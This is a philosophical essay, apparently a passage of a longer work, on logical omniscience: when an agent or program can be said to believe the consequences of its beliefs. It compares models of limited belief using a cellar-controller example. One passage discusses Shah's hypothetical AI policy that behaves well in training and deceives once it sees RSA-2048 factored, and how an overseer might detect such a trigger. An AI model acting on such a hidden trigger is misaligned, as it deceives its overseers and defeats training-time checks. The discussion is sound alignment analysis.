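Closure under believed implication seems much more modest than full closure. Someone solving a sudoku may never have considered the statement "if these digits are printed here, there is a 7 in the bottom corner", and then the principle doesn't apply to her. But the principle becomes as strong as full closure if the agent also believes every logical truth. If p entails q, then "if p then q" is a logical truth, so an agent who believes p also believes "if p then q", and therefore believes q.

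Even the modest version isn't true of people. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (Parikh 2007) describes Jane, who thinks the weather is clear and is about to leave a building without an umbrella. Then she remembers seeing Jack come in with a wet one and concludes that it must be raining. She may have believed all along that a wet umbrella means rain, but she was busy with a phone call when Jack came in and didn't draw the conclusion then.

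People can also believe a statement without believing an equivalent one. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, imagine a man, Chip, who believes the security code on his bank card is 107. Since 107 is the 28th prime number, "the code is 107" and "the code is the 28th prime number" are true in exactly the same situations, but Chip can easily believe one without the other.

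### How the definition leads to omniscience

On what Kipper and colleagues call the classical picture, a belief state is a set of possible situations. They credit this picture to Jaakko Hintikka, who published it in 1962, and to Robert Stalnaker's work of 1984. Let W be the set of all possible situations, B the set of those compatible with everything an agent believes, and P the set of those in which the statement p is true. The agent believes p if and only if

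B ⊆ P,

which means that p is true in every situation in B. Now suppose that p entails q. Then q is true wherever p is, so P is part of Q, the set of situations in which q is true. We therefore have

B ⊆ P ⊆ Q,

and the agent believes q. If several beliefs entail q only when taken together, each of them is true throughout B, so q is too.

For example, Chip's B contains only situations in which his code is 107. Since 107 is prime in all of them, he believes that his code is prime. He also believes every truth of logic and mathematics, because these truths hold throughout W, and B is part of W.

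This derivation does not depend on how the agent reasons, or on whether it reasons at all. This is also why, under the possible-situations definition, the burglar alarm knew everything that followed from what it knew.

Logicians have proposed many ways to change the definition, and *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares four of them. But Parikh complains that if we start with a logic that produces omniscience and then adjust it, we may never ask what we are trying to describe. He thinks we first need some way of telling what a person believes.

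### What goes wrong if we ascribe every consequence

Peano's axioms are a short list of statements about whole numbers from which most of ordinary arithmetic follows. One is that different numbers have different successors. A student can learn the axioms in an afternoon. If she believed everything that follows from her beliefs, she would know all the theorems by that evening, which Parikh calls absurd. Denying that she believes the axioms until she has seen all their consequences would avoid this conclusion, but it would also imply that nobody has ever believed the axioms.

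Parikh also mentions Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had proved or refuted when he wrote. The conjecture is either true in every possible situation or false in every one, so by the classical definition everybody already believed the right answer. Mathematicians had been thinking about the question since 1742, so we can't explain this away by saying that people hadn't considered it.

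The same point holds for a number small enough to factor by hand. Suppose a student who knows how to multiply sees a locked door with the number 8633 on it. She reads in a note that the lock opens if she enters the number's smaller prime factor, and that she has one try and ten seconds. The rules of multiplication entail that 8633 is 89 × 97. But she divides by one prime after another, the first 23 fail, and she runs out of time and guesses. She wanted to get in, so if she had believed that the answer was 89, she would have entered it.

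Someone who insists that she did believe it has to explain the guess in some other way, perhaps as a slip or a secret wish to stay outside, and will need a similar explanation for every such lock. Now suppose we give her ten minutes and a pencil, and she enters 89. She still wants the same thing, and nobody has told her anything about the number, so the simplest explanation is that she has acquired a belief.

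She acquired it by deduction, which raises an old puzzle. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy to double the area of a square whose side is 2. The boy first suggests a side of 4, which gives an area of 16 instead of 8, and then a side of 3, which gives 9. Socrates proposes using the diagonal of the original square as the new side, and the boy agrees. Socrates concludes that the boy had the right notions in him from the start. Parikh points out that the boy then shouldn't have needed a deduction, yet Socrates used one to change the boy's mind.

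This argument assumes that the boy received no new information. A defender of closure could dispute that, since Socrates suggested the diagonal. Jane's umbrella is a better example because she changes her mind without outside help.

Closure has even stranger results for people whose beliefs conflict. Parikh takes an example from Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Of the students asked, 47 out of 93 at Princeton and 164 out of 293 at the University of Michigan gave the wrong answer. The tempting wrong answer is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. A student who gives that answer has beliefs that can't all be true, and anything follows from a contradiction. If she believes that the total is $1.10, it follows that either the total is $1.10 or pigs can fly. Her answer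 also implies that the total is not $1.10, so it follows that pigs can fly, and under closure she believes that too.

Under the classical definition, no situation fits all of her beliefs, so B is empty, and the empty set is part of every set. Versions of the definition that require B to contain at least one situation can't describe her at all. Parikh calls an agent *incomplete* if it fails to accept something that follows from what it accepts, and *incoherent* if it denies something that follows. Most of us are both, and because we are incomplete, our incoherence doesn't lead us to believe everything. Likewise, if a typing error in a database puts someone's year of death before his year of birth, we don't conclude that it believes every claim.

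Shimi didn't say why it would be unreasonable to ascribe every consequence to a program, but we can construct two arguments from Christiano's requirements. One uses the hard-work test. Suppose an interpreter says that a text file containing only Peano's axioms believes 8633 is 89 × 97. She had to factor the number herself, without help from the file. She could instead ascribe "all the consequences" to the file without working any of them out, but to use that ascription to determine whether the file believes 8633 is prime, she would still have to do the work herself.

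The other argument concerns the overseer, a question-answering system that Christiano wanted to be better informed than a program under every reasonable ascription, while being only slightly more powerful than the program. If we could reasonably ascribe to the text file every consequence of its axioms, an observer who trusted the axioms would defer to the file on every theorem, so the overseer would have to get all of them right too. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof or a refutation, but it would search forever on any statement that the axioms leave open. No program that always gives an answer can be right about every statement that the axioms prove or refute. A file of a few hundred characters would therefore count as better informed than any system that answers every question.

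Christiano ascribes beliefs to the question-answering system by asking it questions, so he credits it only with what it answers. This gives him a reason to deny it the same credit for having the axioms too, but doesn't prove that the ascription is false. The student's guess at the lock is better evidence that it is false.

Christiano was more careful about a program that reasons by deduction. The program takes the facts of a case and some general axioms, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying, and makes a few deductions from them. He suggested ascribing to it beliefs in the statements that this process produces.

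### Beliefs about sentences

Stalnaker defends the classical picture by connecting belief to action. As Kipper and colleagues explain it, someone who believes p is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if p and their other beliefs were true. This accounts for much of what we say about belief. For example, when someone comes to believe that she left her keys on the table, she usually stops believing that they are in her pocket, without having to think it through.

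It also lets us ascribe beliefs to animals. Parikh defines a kind of belief, *e-belief*, that doesn't require language. An agent e-believes whatever is true in all the normal situations in which its plan would succeed. A dog digging for a bone therefore e-believes that there is a bone where it is digging. This kind of belief is closed under consequence, for the same reason as before, so Parikh remarks that creatures without language turn out to be logically omniscient. His definition implies that the dog also e-believes Fermat's Last Theorem. This is harmless, since it means only that the theorem is true in all the normal situations in which the dog's plan would succeed, but it doesn't explain anything the dog does.

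Even e-beliefs are closed under logical consequence only within a single plan. Someone might drive a colleague to the airport for a two-week holiday and then arrange a meeting three days later that can't go ahead without him.

For language users, Parikh adds a second kind of belief, *i-belief*. An agent i-believes a sentence if it plans to do one thing if the sentence is true and another if it is not, and then does the first. To decide, the agent may try to derive the sentence from others it already accepts, but its time and energy are limited, so its i-beliefs needn't be closed under logical consequence. The student at the door has such a plan. She will enter 89 if she accepts that 89 is a factor, but she doesn't come to accept this within ten seconds. The dog never faces such a choice about Fermat's Last Theorem.

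Stalnaker needs a different explanation of the student's ignorance, because on his view what she believes is a set of situations, not a sentence. "8633 is 89 × 97" is true in every situation, so she can't fail to believe it. Instead, she fails to realise that the sentence expresses something true. Philosophers call this the *metalinguistic* solution. In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Soysal describes it as the view that what people believe or fail to believe in mathematics are relations between sentences and what those sentences express.

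This works well for names. In another of Parikh's examples, Lois Lane plans to ask Clark Kent about dinner if she sees him, but she doesn't ask when Superman appears on her balcony. We can say that she doesn't know "Clark Kent" is a name for the man in front of her, and she couldn't have worked that out just by thinking about the two names.

The student is in a different position. She knows what "8633", "89" and "97" refer to, and what the multiplication sign means, and these facts about the language are enough to determine whether the sentence is true. If her beliefs about language are closed under consequence, she must know that the sentence is true as well, and so we have only moved the problem. Soysal, who defends the metalinguistic solution, regards this as its most pressing problem, and responds by combining the solution with a computational model of belief. (Stalnaker's own response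 was to divide a person's beliefs into separate fragments.)

### Ideal agents and implicit beliefs

Some defenders accept that no real agent is omniscient but say the classical picture describes an ideally rational one, much as physicists calculate how a ball would roll without friction. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, says the most common response to the problem is that we may require an ideally rational person to be omniscient. He argues that no interpretation of "ideally rational" makes this defensible. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, take the fundamental problem to be about arbitrary agents, not ideal ones. Anyone interpreting a real program has this problem, whatever we decide about ideal agents.

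The idealisation can still be accurate when there is little to work out. In Parikh's example, Jill considers only three statements. She believes that the first is true and that the other two are either both true or both false. Three statements can be true or false in 2³ = 8 ways, and her beliefs leave two of these open. She can decide whether to accept a compound statement by checking it against both. Counting equivalent statements as one, there are 2⁸ = 256 compound statements. She accepts the 64 that are true in both cases, rejects the 64 that are false in both, and suspends judgement on the other 128.

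Jill can therefore be omniscient about these three statements, though Parikh adds that she would have to do each calculation and couldn't just consult her feelings. With 300 statements instead of three, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of true and false, far too many to check one by one. The idealisation also suits chess poorly, because the players we want to explain have to search for a good move.

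Another defence distinguishes a system's *explicit* beliefs, which it holds or can readily produce, from its *implicit* beliefs, which only follow from the explicit ones. We can then say that the student implicitly believes every theorem of arithmetic. This is a useful way to describe what her information commits her to. For example, if she proves that two of her beliefs conflict, she has to give one of them up, even if she hadn't noticed the conflict before.

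But calling the theorems implicit beliefs doesn't give us a reason to use them to explain what she does or to judge whether she is honest. Suppose we ask her whether 8633 is prime and she says she doesn't know. If we judge her by her implicit beliefs, her answer is false and she is hiding something. The same problem arose with Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty, which counts an agent as dishonest when it has merely overlooked a bug.

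### Stich against Dennett

In *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later papers, Dennett treated a system as having the beliefs it ought to have. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), Stich argues that a system with the beliefs it ought to have would believe all logical truths and every consequence of its beliefs, and would never contradict itself. People aren't like this, so he concludes that if we replaced our ordinary notion of belief with Dennett's, we could no longer describe people's mistakes.

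Stich's example is an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin by setting the controls wrongly. Perhaps the computer was down and he made an error calculating the setting by hand. Or perhaps he saw a nearby asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. We give explanations like these all the time, and they make no sense if the astronaut believes everything that follows from what he knows.

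In his early work, Dennett replied that when a prediction fails, we first suspect that the person lacked some information or wanted something else, and in extreme cases we stop treating them as rational. Stich answers that people don't do this. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he is cheating or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents.

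Stich also describes Oscar, a factory engineer who has to stop any operation that might cause an explosion. After an explosion, an expert testifies that Oscar's data entailed an equation that every competent engineer recognises as a sign of danger. But seeing that the data entailed it required a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved only six months after the accident, so Oscar can't be blamed for failing to draw the conclusion.

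Otto's job is to memorise some instructions, one of which is to evacuate the building if the red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. He couldn't excuse himself by saying that he knew the instruction and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. Unless we find some hidden motive or belief, we can't make sense of his inaction. Stich thinks that obvious failures like this make us doubt our ascriptions of belief, while a failure like Oscar's does not.

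Dennett replied to Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). One way to defend the intentional stance is to give up closure and keep rationality. Oscar was rational by any ordinary standard, since he did what a competent engineer could do with the mathematics then available. We might therefore say that a system ought to believe only what it can work out with its own methods in the time it has. This is close to McCarthy's criterion about sufficiently obvious consequences.

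The defence conflicts with Dennett's view that a description of a system's beliefs should imply nothing about its program. Stich reports that Dennett imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, built to behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary, while Sally uses a different method, so her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Dennett thought that we could ascribe all of Mary's beliefs to both robots. But if a system's beliefs depend on what it can work out in time, differences in delays and errors can change which beliefs we should ascribe. Sally might factor 8633 in a second, before Mary has even started, and they would then have different beliefs about the lock.

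### A moose, a simulation and a code

Ascribing only the statements that a system has actually considered would be too restrictive. Kipper and colleagues describe a driver who sees a moose on the road and swerves to avoid it. It is fair to say that she believes the moose is larger than a golf ball, even if she has never put this into words. She wouldn't have swerved so hard for something the size of a golf ball, and if a passenger asked her which was larger, she could answer at once.

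Christiano was willing to ascribe far more beliefs to the program that simulates every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob. He allowed that we could say it believes everything the outcome of the simulation implies. This differs from closure because he ascribes the beliefs on the basis of the outcome, which the program has to compute. If the laws in the model are deterministic, the positions and velocities of the atoms at noon already entail where the atoms will be at five past, so by closure the program would have its beliefs about five past twelve before it had calculated anything.

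Even so, saying that the program believes "everything that the outcome implies" seems too generous. If Bob is holding an encrypted letter, the positions of the atoms in the ink may determine the message, but an interpreter would have to break the code to read it. We have no more reason to say the program believes the message than to say the text file believes its theorems. Other cases are less clear. Shah noted that whether a simulation "knows" if the people in it are happy depends on details of what "know" means that nobody had yet worked out.

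Shah also described an AI policy that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The policy would behave perfectly throughout training, as long as nobody showed it the factors. In Shah's view, such a system can't really be said to "know" that it will deceive us in the future.

Two reasons support this verdict. The policy has no information about whether anyone will ever show it the factors. And a rule for what to do in some situation needn't include a description of oneself doing it, just as McCarthy's thermostat turns on the heat without having any opinion about whether the heat is on. The possible-situations definition gives a different result. In every situation in which the machine contains this rule, the machine would misbehave if it saw the factors, so on that definition it knows that it would. Closure would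 go further and credit a policy that stores RSA-2048 and the rules of multiplication with already knowing the factors, even though it has to wait for someone else to find them.

Lacking the belief does not make the policy safer. An overseer who knew only what the policy knows could still be surprised when it misbehaved. To find the problem, she has to examine the rule itself. Christiano suggested letting a tester describe a situation, such as "the system sees that RSA-2048 has been factored", without producing it, since producing this one would require factoring the number.

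So we have to ascribe some consequences, such as the size of the moose, and not others, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Parikh argues that we can't separate them by how obvious the inference is, because a chain of obvious steps can lead to something that isn't obvious. For example, 89 × 97 is plainly 89 × 100 − 89 × 3, which is 8900 − 267, which is 8633. This is a problem for a suggestion he attributes to Stalnaker, that statements come in small groups and anyone who believes one member of a group believes them all. If each step of the calculation stays within a group, anyone who believes the first statement believes the last, and the student at the door already knows the answer. People also differ in what they find obvious, as when a chess champion sees twenty moves ahead in an endgame and most players can't.

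Counting the steps in an inference doesn't tell us whether someone believes its conclusion either. If a customer sits down at a bar, we can assume the bartender knows he wants a drink. But if a woman phones her husband to say she has a doctor's appointment at 2:30, she may wonder afterwards, knowing him, whether he realised that she can't pick up their daughter at 3. This inference is hardly longer than the bartender's. As Parikh says, whether we ascribe the conclusion to someone depends less on any objective distance between the two statements than on what we know of the person's habits.

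## Which consequences to ascribe: models of limited belief

When we ascribe an unspoken conclusion to someone we know well, we rely on our experience of how they think. With a program, we have to say how it reasons. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) point out in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* that writing facts in a formal language doesn't by itself determine which conclusions a machine can act on, and that we must also specify what sort of reasoning we expect of it. Logicians and philosophers have proposed many such specifications, and we can compare what each implies about one small system.

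Suppose that a controller looks after a cellar with a pump and a water tank. It stores four sentences:

- The pump has stopped (p).
- If the pump has stopped, the tank is filling (if p then q).
- If the tank is filling, it will overflow (if q then r).
- If the tank will overflow, the cellar will flood (if r then s).

When someone asks the controller whether a statement is true, it has time for one inference, in which it combines a statement with a conditional to reach a new statement. It answers "yes" if the statement it was asked about is in its store or if it can reach it in that one inference. Otherwise it says that it doesn't know. It doesn't keep its conclusions for the next question. So it will tell us that the pump has stopped and that the tank is filling (q), but not that the tank will overflow (r) or that the cellar will flood (s). A good model should therefore ascribe q to it, but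 not r or s.

### Choosing the sentences or the worlds

In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque gave a formal logic for explicit and implicit belief. The controller implicitly believes q, r, s and everything else that follows from its store. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with *situations*, in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither. "If p then q" is true in a situation if p is false there or q is true there. In a situation where p is both true and false, p and "if p then q" are both true even if q is not. If the controller's explicit beliefs allow such a situation, it explicitly believes p and the conditional but not q.

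This blocks omniscience, but it also loses the one consequence that the controller can reach. *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert 2000) makes a similar complaint about many logics of explicit belief. Someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog, yet these logics don't let us infer that belief. They can also ascribe too many beliefs, because explicit belief is still closed under a weaker logic. For example, the controller explicitly believes "the pump has stopped or the moon is made of cheese", and every other statement that we can make by adding "or" and another statement to p.

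Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's 1988 model adds a list of the sentences an agent is *aware* of. The agent explicitly believes the sentences on this list that it also implicitly believes. If the list contains the four stored sentences and q, the model gives the right answer for the controller. But the model also allows a list that contains s but not q or r, and the controller would then believe that the cellar will flood without believing that the tank is filling. Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009), in *Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs under Bounded Resources*, object that the model does not explain how an agent's awareness is connected to its limited resources. An interpreter could compile the list by asking the controller about each sentence and including those it answers "yes" to, but such a list would not explain the controller's answers.

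In 1975 Hintikka suggested another repair, which Veikko Rantala developed into a formal semantics. An agent still believes whatever is true in every world compatible with its beliefs, but some of these worlds are now *impossible*, meaning that the laws of logic can fail in them. For the controller, we can include a world in which p, q and the three conditionals are all true but r and s are not. The controller then believes q without believing r or s.

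The usual complaint about impossible worlds is that they permit any set of beliefs. If we place no restrictions on them, then for any list of sentences there is a world in which exactly those sentences are true. We could describe a controller that believes "p and q" but believes neither p nor q. Perhaps people can be this strange. The philosopher Daniel Nolan imagined a person who thinks a god is beyond logic, and believes that the god both exists and doesn't exist without believing that it doesn't exist. A model of belief perhaps shouldn't declare such a person impossible. But a model that fits every pattern of belief gives us no reason to ascribe q to the controller and not s.

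### Describing the mechanism

These models restrict the sentences or the worlds without describing how the agent reasons. Kurt Konolige's *deduction model*, from the 1980s, starts from the reasoning instead. An agent has a set of stored sentences and a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete, and it believes everything it can derive by applying the rules any number of times. The model explains an agent's ignorance well when the agent lacks a rule. It doesn't help with the controller, whose only rule is *modus ponens*, which derives q from p and "if p then q". The controller believes q, r and s if we include the rule, and none of them if we leave it out. As Alechina and colleagues note, the model doesn't account for the time or memory the derivations need.

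Kaplan and Schubert allow any mechanism that always answers in a finite time. In their view, to believe something is to be able to see without conscious effort that it is true, given what one has learned. Most people who can answer "Is Copenhagen north of Rome?" will say that they have known the answer for years, even if they have never considered the question. But they have to count letters to tell whether the full names of Lincoln's and Kennedy's assassins are equally long (both have 15), and they will say that they worked this out and now know it.

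Kaplan and Schubert describe an agent's *belief machine* with two functions. TELL(S, φ) is the state the machine enters from S when we give it the sentence φ. ASK(S, φ) is its yes-or-no answer when we ask it about φ in state S. The agent believes φ if ASK(S, φ) = yes. The machine may store its information in any form, including diagrams, and may do some reasoning before it answers.

This fits the controller exactly, since ASK returns "yes" for q and "no" for r and s. But Kaplan and Schubert also wanted one agent to be able to work out another's beliefs by simulation. Suppose we know that the controller believes certain sentences. We TELL those sentences to a machine of the same kind in its initial state, then ASK it about another sentence. If ASK returns "yes", we conclude that the controller believes that sentence too. Kaplan and Schubert proved that this method never gives a false result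 if the machine meets three conditions, including that telling it something it already believes doesn't change its beliefs.

The controller breaks this condition. It believes q, but if we TELL it q, q goes into its store and r is then only one inference away. So an interpreter who learns that the controller believes q, and adds q to her simulated copy, will wrongly conclude that it believes r. If she adds r as well, she will conclude that it believes s. We could redesign the controller to ignore anything it already believes, but then its beliefs would depend on the order in which we told it things, which breaks another of the conditions. If we told it q first, it would store q and believe r, but if we told it q last, it would ignore q and not believe r.

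Kaplan and Schubert's conditions work best for a machine that finishes all its automatic inferences before answering. An agent can discover more by reflection and then give the result to its belief machine, but Kaplan and Schubert count this as a change of belief. For a system that runs out of time partway through its automatic reasoning, simulation is safe only if the interpreter starts from what the system stores rather than from everything it believes.

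### Putting a price on the answer

In 1994 Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a model of *algorithmic knowledge*, in which an agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and the agent's current data and returns "yes", "no" or "?". The agent knows a sentence if the algorithm returns "yes" for it. To prevent false knowledge, we can require the algorithm to be *sound*, which means it returns "yes" only for sentences that are true in every situation the agent can't rule out. If we describe the controller's algorithm as stopping after one inference, the controller knows q, and the algorithm returns "?" for r and s.

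The model doesn't impose this limit. An algorithm that took a century to return "yes" would still give its owner knowledge today, and one that returned "?" for everything would count as sound. Ho Ngoc Duc added time to the model by saying that an agent knows a sentence "within n" if it can reliably derive a "yes" in n units of time. If each inference takes one unit, the controller could know q within 1, r within 2 and s within 3. We presumably don't have a separate concept of knowledge for every length of time, but we can choose a threshold that suits the occasion. For example, a baseball player who needs three hours to calculate where a ball will land doesn't know where it will land in the sense needed to catch it.

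*The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (2018) also uses graded limits. Level 0 contains only what someone has written in the system's knowledge base, and each higher level adds conclusions drawn from the level below. If we allowed one use of modus ponens per level, the controller would believe p at level 0, q at level 1 and so on. Levels are meant to make the limit easier to understand. If we instead stopped an ordinary theorem prover after a second, it would be hard to say in advance what the system would believe. Levels are also meant to keep the amount of computation small at the low levels that everyday tasks should need.

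A recent model puts a time threshold back into the framework of impossible worlds. Let A be the procedure by which an agent answers questions, and ε the longest time that counts as easy. A world is compatible with the agent's beliefs if every sentence to which A says "yes" within ε is true there, and no sentence to which A says "no" within ε is true there. It follows that

the agent believes φ if and only if A answers "yes" to φ within ε.

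If A quickly returns "yes" for φ, then φ is true in every compatible world by definition. Conversely, there is an impossible world where the true sentences are exactly those for which A quickly returns "yes". This world is compatible with the agent's beliefs, so any sentence without a quick "yes" is not true in at least one compatible world. With ε set to one inference, the controller believes its four stored sentences and q.

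The threshold and the procedure alone determine what to ascribe here. The worlds are useful for other reasons, such as describing learning as ruling worlds out. They also help us include behaviour other than speech. Stalnaker's examples include a shrewd but inarticulate chess player who can use information to choose a move but not to answer a question. For such a player, a quick "yes" can represent a quick action.

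Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets set a limit based on the length of proofs instead of the time an agent takes. By their test, a logic of knowledge avoids omniscience if, whenever it proves that an agent knows F, there is a proof of F whose length is at most some polynomial in the length of that claim. Ordinary logics of knowledge seem to fail, because "the agent knows F" is barely longer than F, while the shortest proof of F may be enormously longer. The test is easier to pass if each claim has to include the agent's reason. If a is the controller's reason for p, and b, c and d are its reasons for the three conditionals, we can write:

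b·a is a reason for q.

c·(b·a) is a reason for r.

d·(c·(b·a)) is a reason for s.

Each dot stands for one inference, so a claim that someone knows a distant consequence has to be long enough to include a dot for each inference behind it. If we ascribe to the controller only conclusions whose reasons contain at most one dot, we get q and nothing further. We have to add this limit ourselves, because a polynomial bound limits how fast proofs may grow as claims get longer but doesn't determine whether a particular controller has time for one inference or three.

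### Available for one task and not for another

All these models assume that an agent either has a piece of information or lacks it. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe two people working on a crossword who need a six-letter English word ending in MT. One writes DREAMT, while the other can't think of a word. Both know how to spell "dreamt", could use it in an essay, and would say "yes" if asked whether it is an English word that ends in MT. But only one can use this information to fill in the blanks.

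Suppose a program stores 100,000 words in alphabetical order and has time for only 50 comparisons. It can check whether "dreamt" is on the list by repeatedly looking at the middle word and discarding half of the list, which takes at most 17 comparisons. But to find a word that ends in MT, it may have to look at all 100,000 words, so it will probably run out of time. We therefore can't usefully say whether the program knows that "dreamt" ends in MT until we say what it needs the information for.

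In the 1980s, Lewis and Stalnaker had explained some failures of reasoning by dividing a person's beliefs into *fragments* that guide action in different situations. Lewis's example was his own belief that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. He suggested that one fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Closure across all his beliefs would have implied that he believed everything, but he didn't, because each fragment was consistent. Once he noticed the conflict, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

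Elga and Rayo represent a person by an *access table*, which pairs each kind of choice with the credences available for making it. The struggling solver has one row for when someone has mentioned "dreamt" and another for when nobody has. Each row is coherent, and the solver acts rationally if he does what is best according to the row for the choice he faces.

They explain reasoning as a series of changes in what a person attends to. A logically competent person must recognise the obvious connections between the sentences they are attending to, but not all the connections between sentences they could attend to. In their example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

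((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W)).

Watson at first thinks the sentence might be true. He then sees that the first bracket amounts to S, that the last amounts to W, and that the middle one rules out having both. The sentence is a contradiction, so he declines the bet. Each step makes some logical information available for later steps.

We can describe the controller in the same way. If it attends to p, q and the conditional that links them, it concludes q, but it has no time to turn to r and then s. This description ascribes the right beliefs as long as the controller attends to one conditional at a time.

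But suppose the controller has all four sentences in view at once and can still make only one inference. Each row of an access table is coherent, so if the controller is certain in one row of p and of all three conditionals, understood in the normal way, it must also be certain of s in that row. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reports an objection of this kind by Bjerring and Tang. An agent may find it obvious that one formula entails a second, and that the second entails a third, but be unable to see that the first entails the third. If both obvious entailments are available in the same row, the entailment from the first formula to the third must be available too. The paper also quotes Soysal's remark that playing chess doesn't make someone stop knowing the rules or the position on the board. It seems ad hoc to suppose that a player's beliefs must be divided whenever she misses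 a winning move.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains limited access by how a system manipulates its representations, without dividing its beliefs into fragments. The paper adapts a simple machine of Stalnaker's that receives two whole numbers. One component detects whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. A third combines their signals, and the machine outputs whether the sum is odd or even. If the first number is even, the first component carries this information, but the machine as a whole can't act on it, because it gives the same output for two even numbers as for two odd ones. A fragment is supposed to guide behaviour in at least some situations, but this information never does, because the machine isn't wired to use it. The machine therefore isn't fragmented.

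The paper then reconsiders Lewis's street. If the fragment in which the street runs east–west and the railway is parallel to it is closed under consequence, it contains the belief that the railway does not run north–south. There should then be some situation in which Lewis would have acted on this belief. But he may never have been disposed to do so. If he had stood on the railway and wanted to see more of it, for example, he might have walked north or south. It may be better to say that he had the three beliefs and hadn't yet done the work of combining them.

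The controller is a clear case for this approach, because it consults its entire store for every question and fails only for lack of time. The crossword is less clear. We can explain the solver's failure by how his memory is organised, but he can use the spelling for some tasks and not for others, and an access table describes this conveniently. Elga and Rayo stay neutral about whether their rows correspond to anything in the mind, so the table can be a good summary of what someone does even if the processing explains it. The paper on processing doesn't claim to completely solve the problem of omniscience, and we would still need to know the mechanism before we could use its approach to make predictions.

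### Small steps and empty models

Most of these models face the same dilemma. We don't want to describe an agent that believes p and "if p then q" but is baffled by q, so we may add a rule that an agent believes whatever is one easy inference from its beliefs. The controller then believes q. But r is one easy inference from q, so it also believes r, and then s. As with Parikh's chains of obvious steps, the rule applies again to each new belief, which brings back full closure. Elga and Rayo show that the same happens with credences if each easy step must preserve an agent's confidence.

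If we drop the rule and put nothing in its place, the model allows any gap. It can then describe a controller that believes all four sentences but could never infer q, or one that believes s and nothing else. When a model fits every set of beliefs, learning some of a system's beliefs gives us no reason to expect any others. Fragmentation can become uninformative in the same way. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the worry that if we distinguish too many kinds of choice, an access table will just be a long list of what someone does in each.

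Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper avoid the rule by distinguishing what an agent believes from what it could come to believe. They write ⟨n⟩Bφ to mean that some chain of n reasoning steps leads the agent to believe φ. For the controller, ⟨1⟩Bq, ⟨2⟩Br and ⟨3⟩Bs hold. A competent agent can come to believe anything that follows from its beliefs within a small number of steps, where the number depends on its resources. This doesn't reintroduce closure, because ⟨1⟩Bq doesn't imply that the controller already believes q. Solaki's *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* takes a similar approach, but also describes how an agent learns and forgets rules, and how applying them affects its cognitive capacity.

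Bjerring and Skipper test competence by asking whether someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is, can immediately say that the streets are wet. A critic can reply that anyone who passes this test already believes that the streets are wet. We would ascribe that belief before the person was asked, just as Kaplan and Schubert would ascribe a belief about the location of Copenhagen. The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty, as Parikh's examples of the bartender and the husband showed. An agent may remember a theorem whose proof has a thousand steps, yet miss a conclusion one step away because it has too many possibilities to search. If the controller also stored 500 conditionals that begin "if the pump has stopped", it could use only one of them before answering. Whether it reached q would depend on how it chose among them, even though q would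 still be one step from its store.

The model with the time threshold ε handles the dilemma more directly, because it counts all the work from the start. The controller would need one inference to say "yes" to q but two to say "yes" to r, because it has to derive q again first. So r can be easy to derive from something the controller believes without being easy for the controller to reach. We can still rule out incompetence by requiring, for example, that an agent that would say "yes" to φ within time i and to ψ within time j would also say "yes" to "φ and ψ" within i + j + k, for some small k.

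A drawback is that, if joining two statements counts as an inference, the controller believes p and believes q but doesn't believe "p and q", since it has used up its time on q. That sounds wrong for such a short conjunction, and we might avoid it by treating this step as taking no time. But then we are choosing the times to suit our intuitions about people. For a program, it makes more sense to measure how long the step actually takes and accept the result.

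Christopher Cherniak's *minimal rationality*, which he proposed in 1981, sets no exact limit. To have beliefs at all, an agent must make some of the sound inferences that would be useful to it, but no particular inference is required. A controller that occasionally failed to infer that the tank was filling could still believe that a stopped pump makes the tank fill. But if it never used this sentence, whatever we told it about the pump, we would have little reason to say it believed the sentence rather than merely stored it. Cherniak also argued that a creature with a large memory has to rely on quick, incomplete searches, so what it recalls will vary with the circumstances, as it did for the two crossword solvers.

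This condition avoids both closure and emptiness because it requires "some" rather than "all" or "none". But it is a condition on having beliefs and doesn't determine which consequences to ascribe. An interpreter who knows only that the controller is minimally rational can't predict whether it will warn her about the tank.

### When the reasoning strategy is unknown

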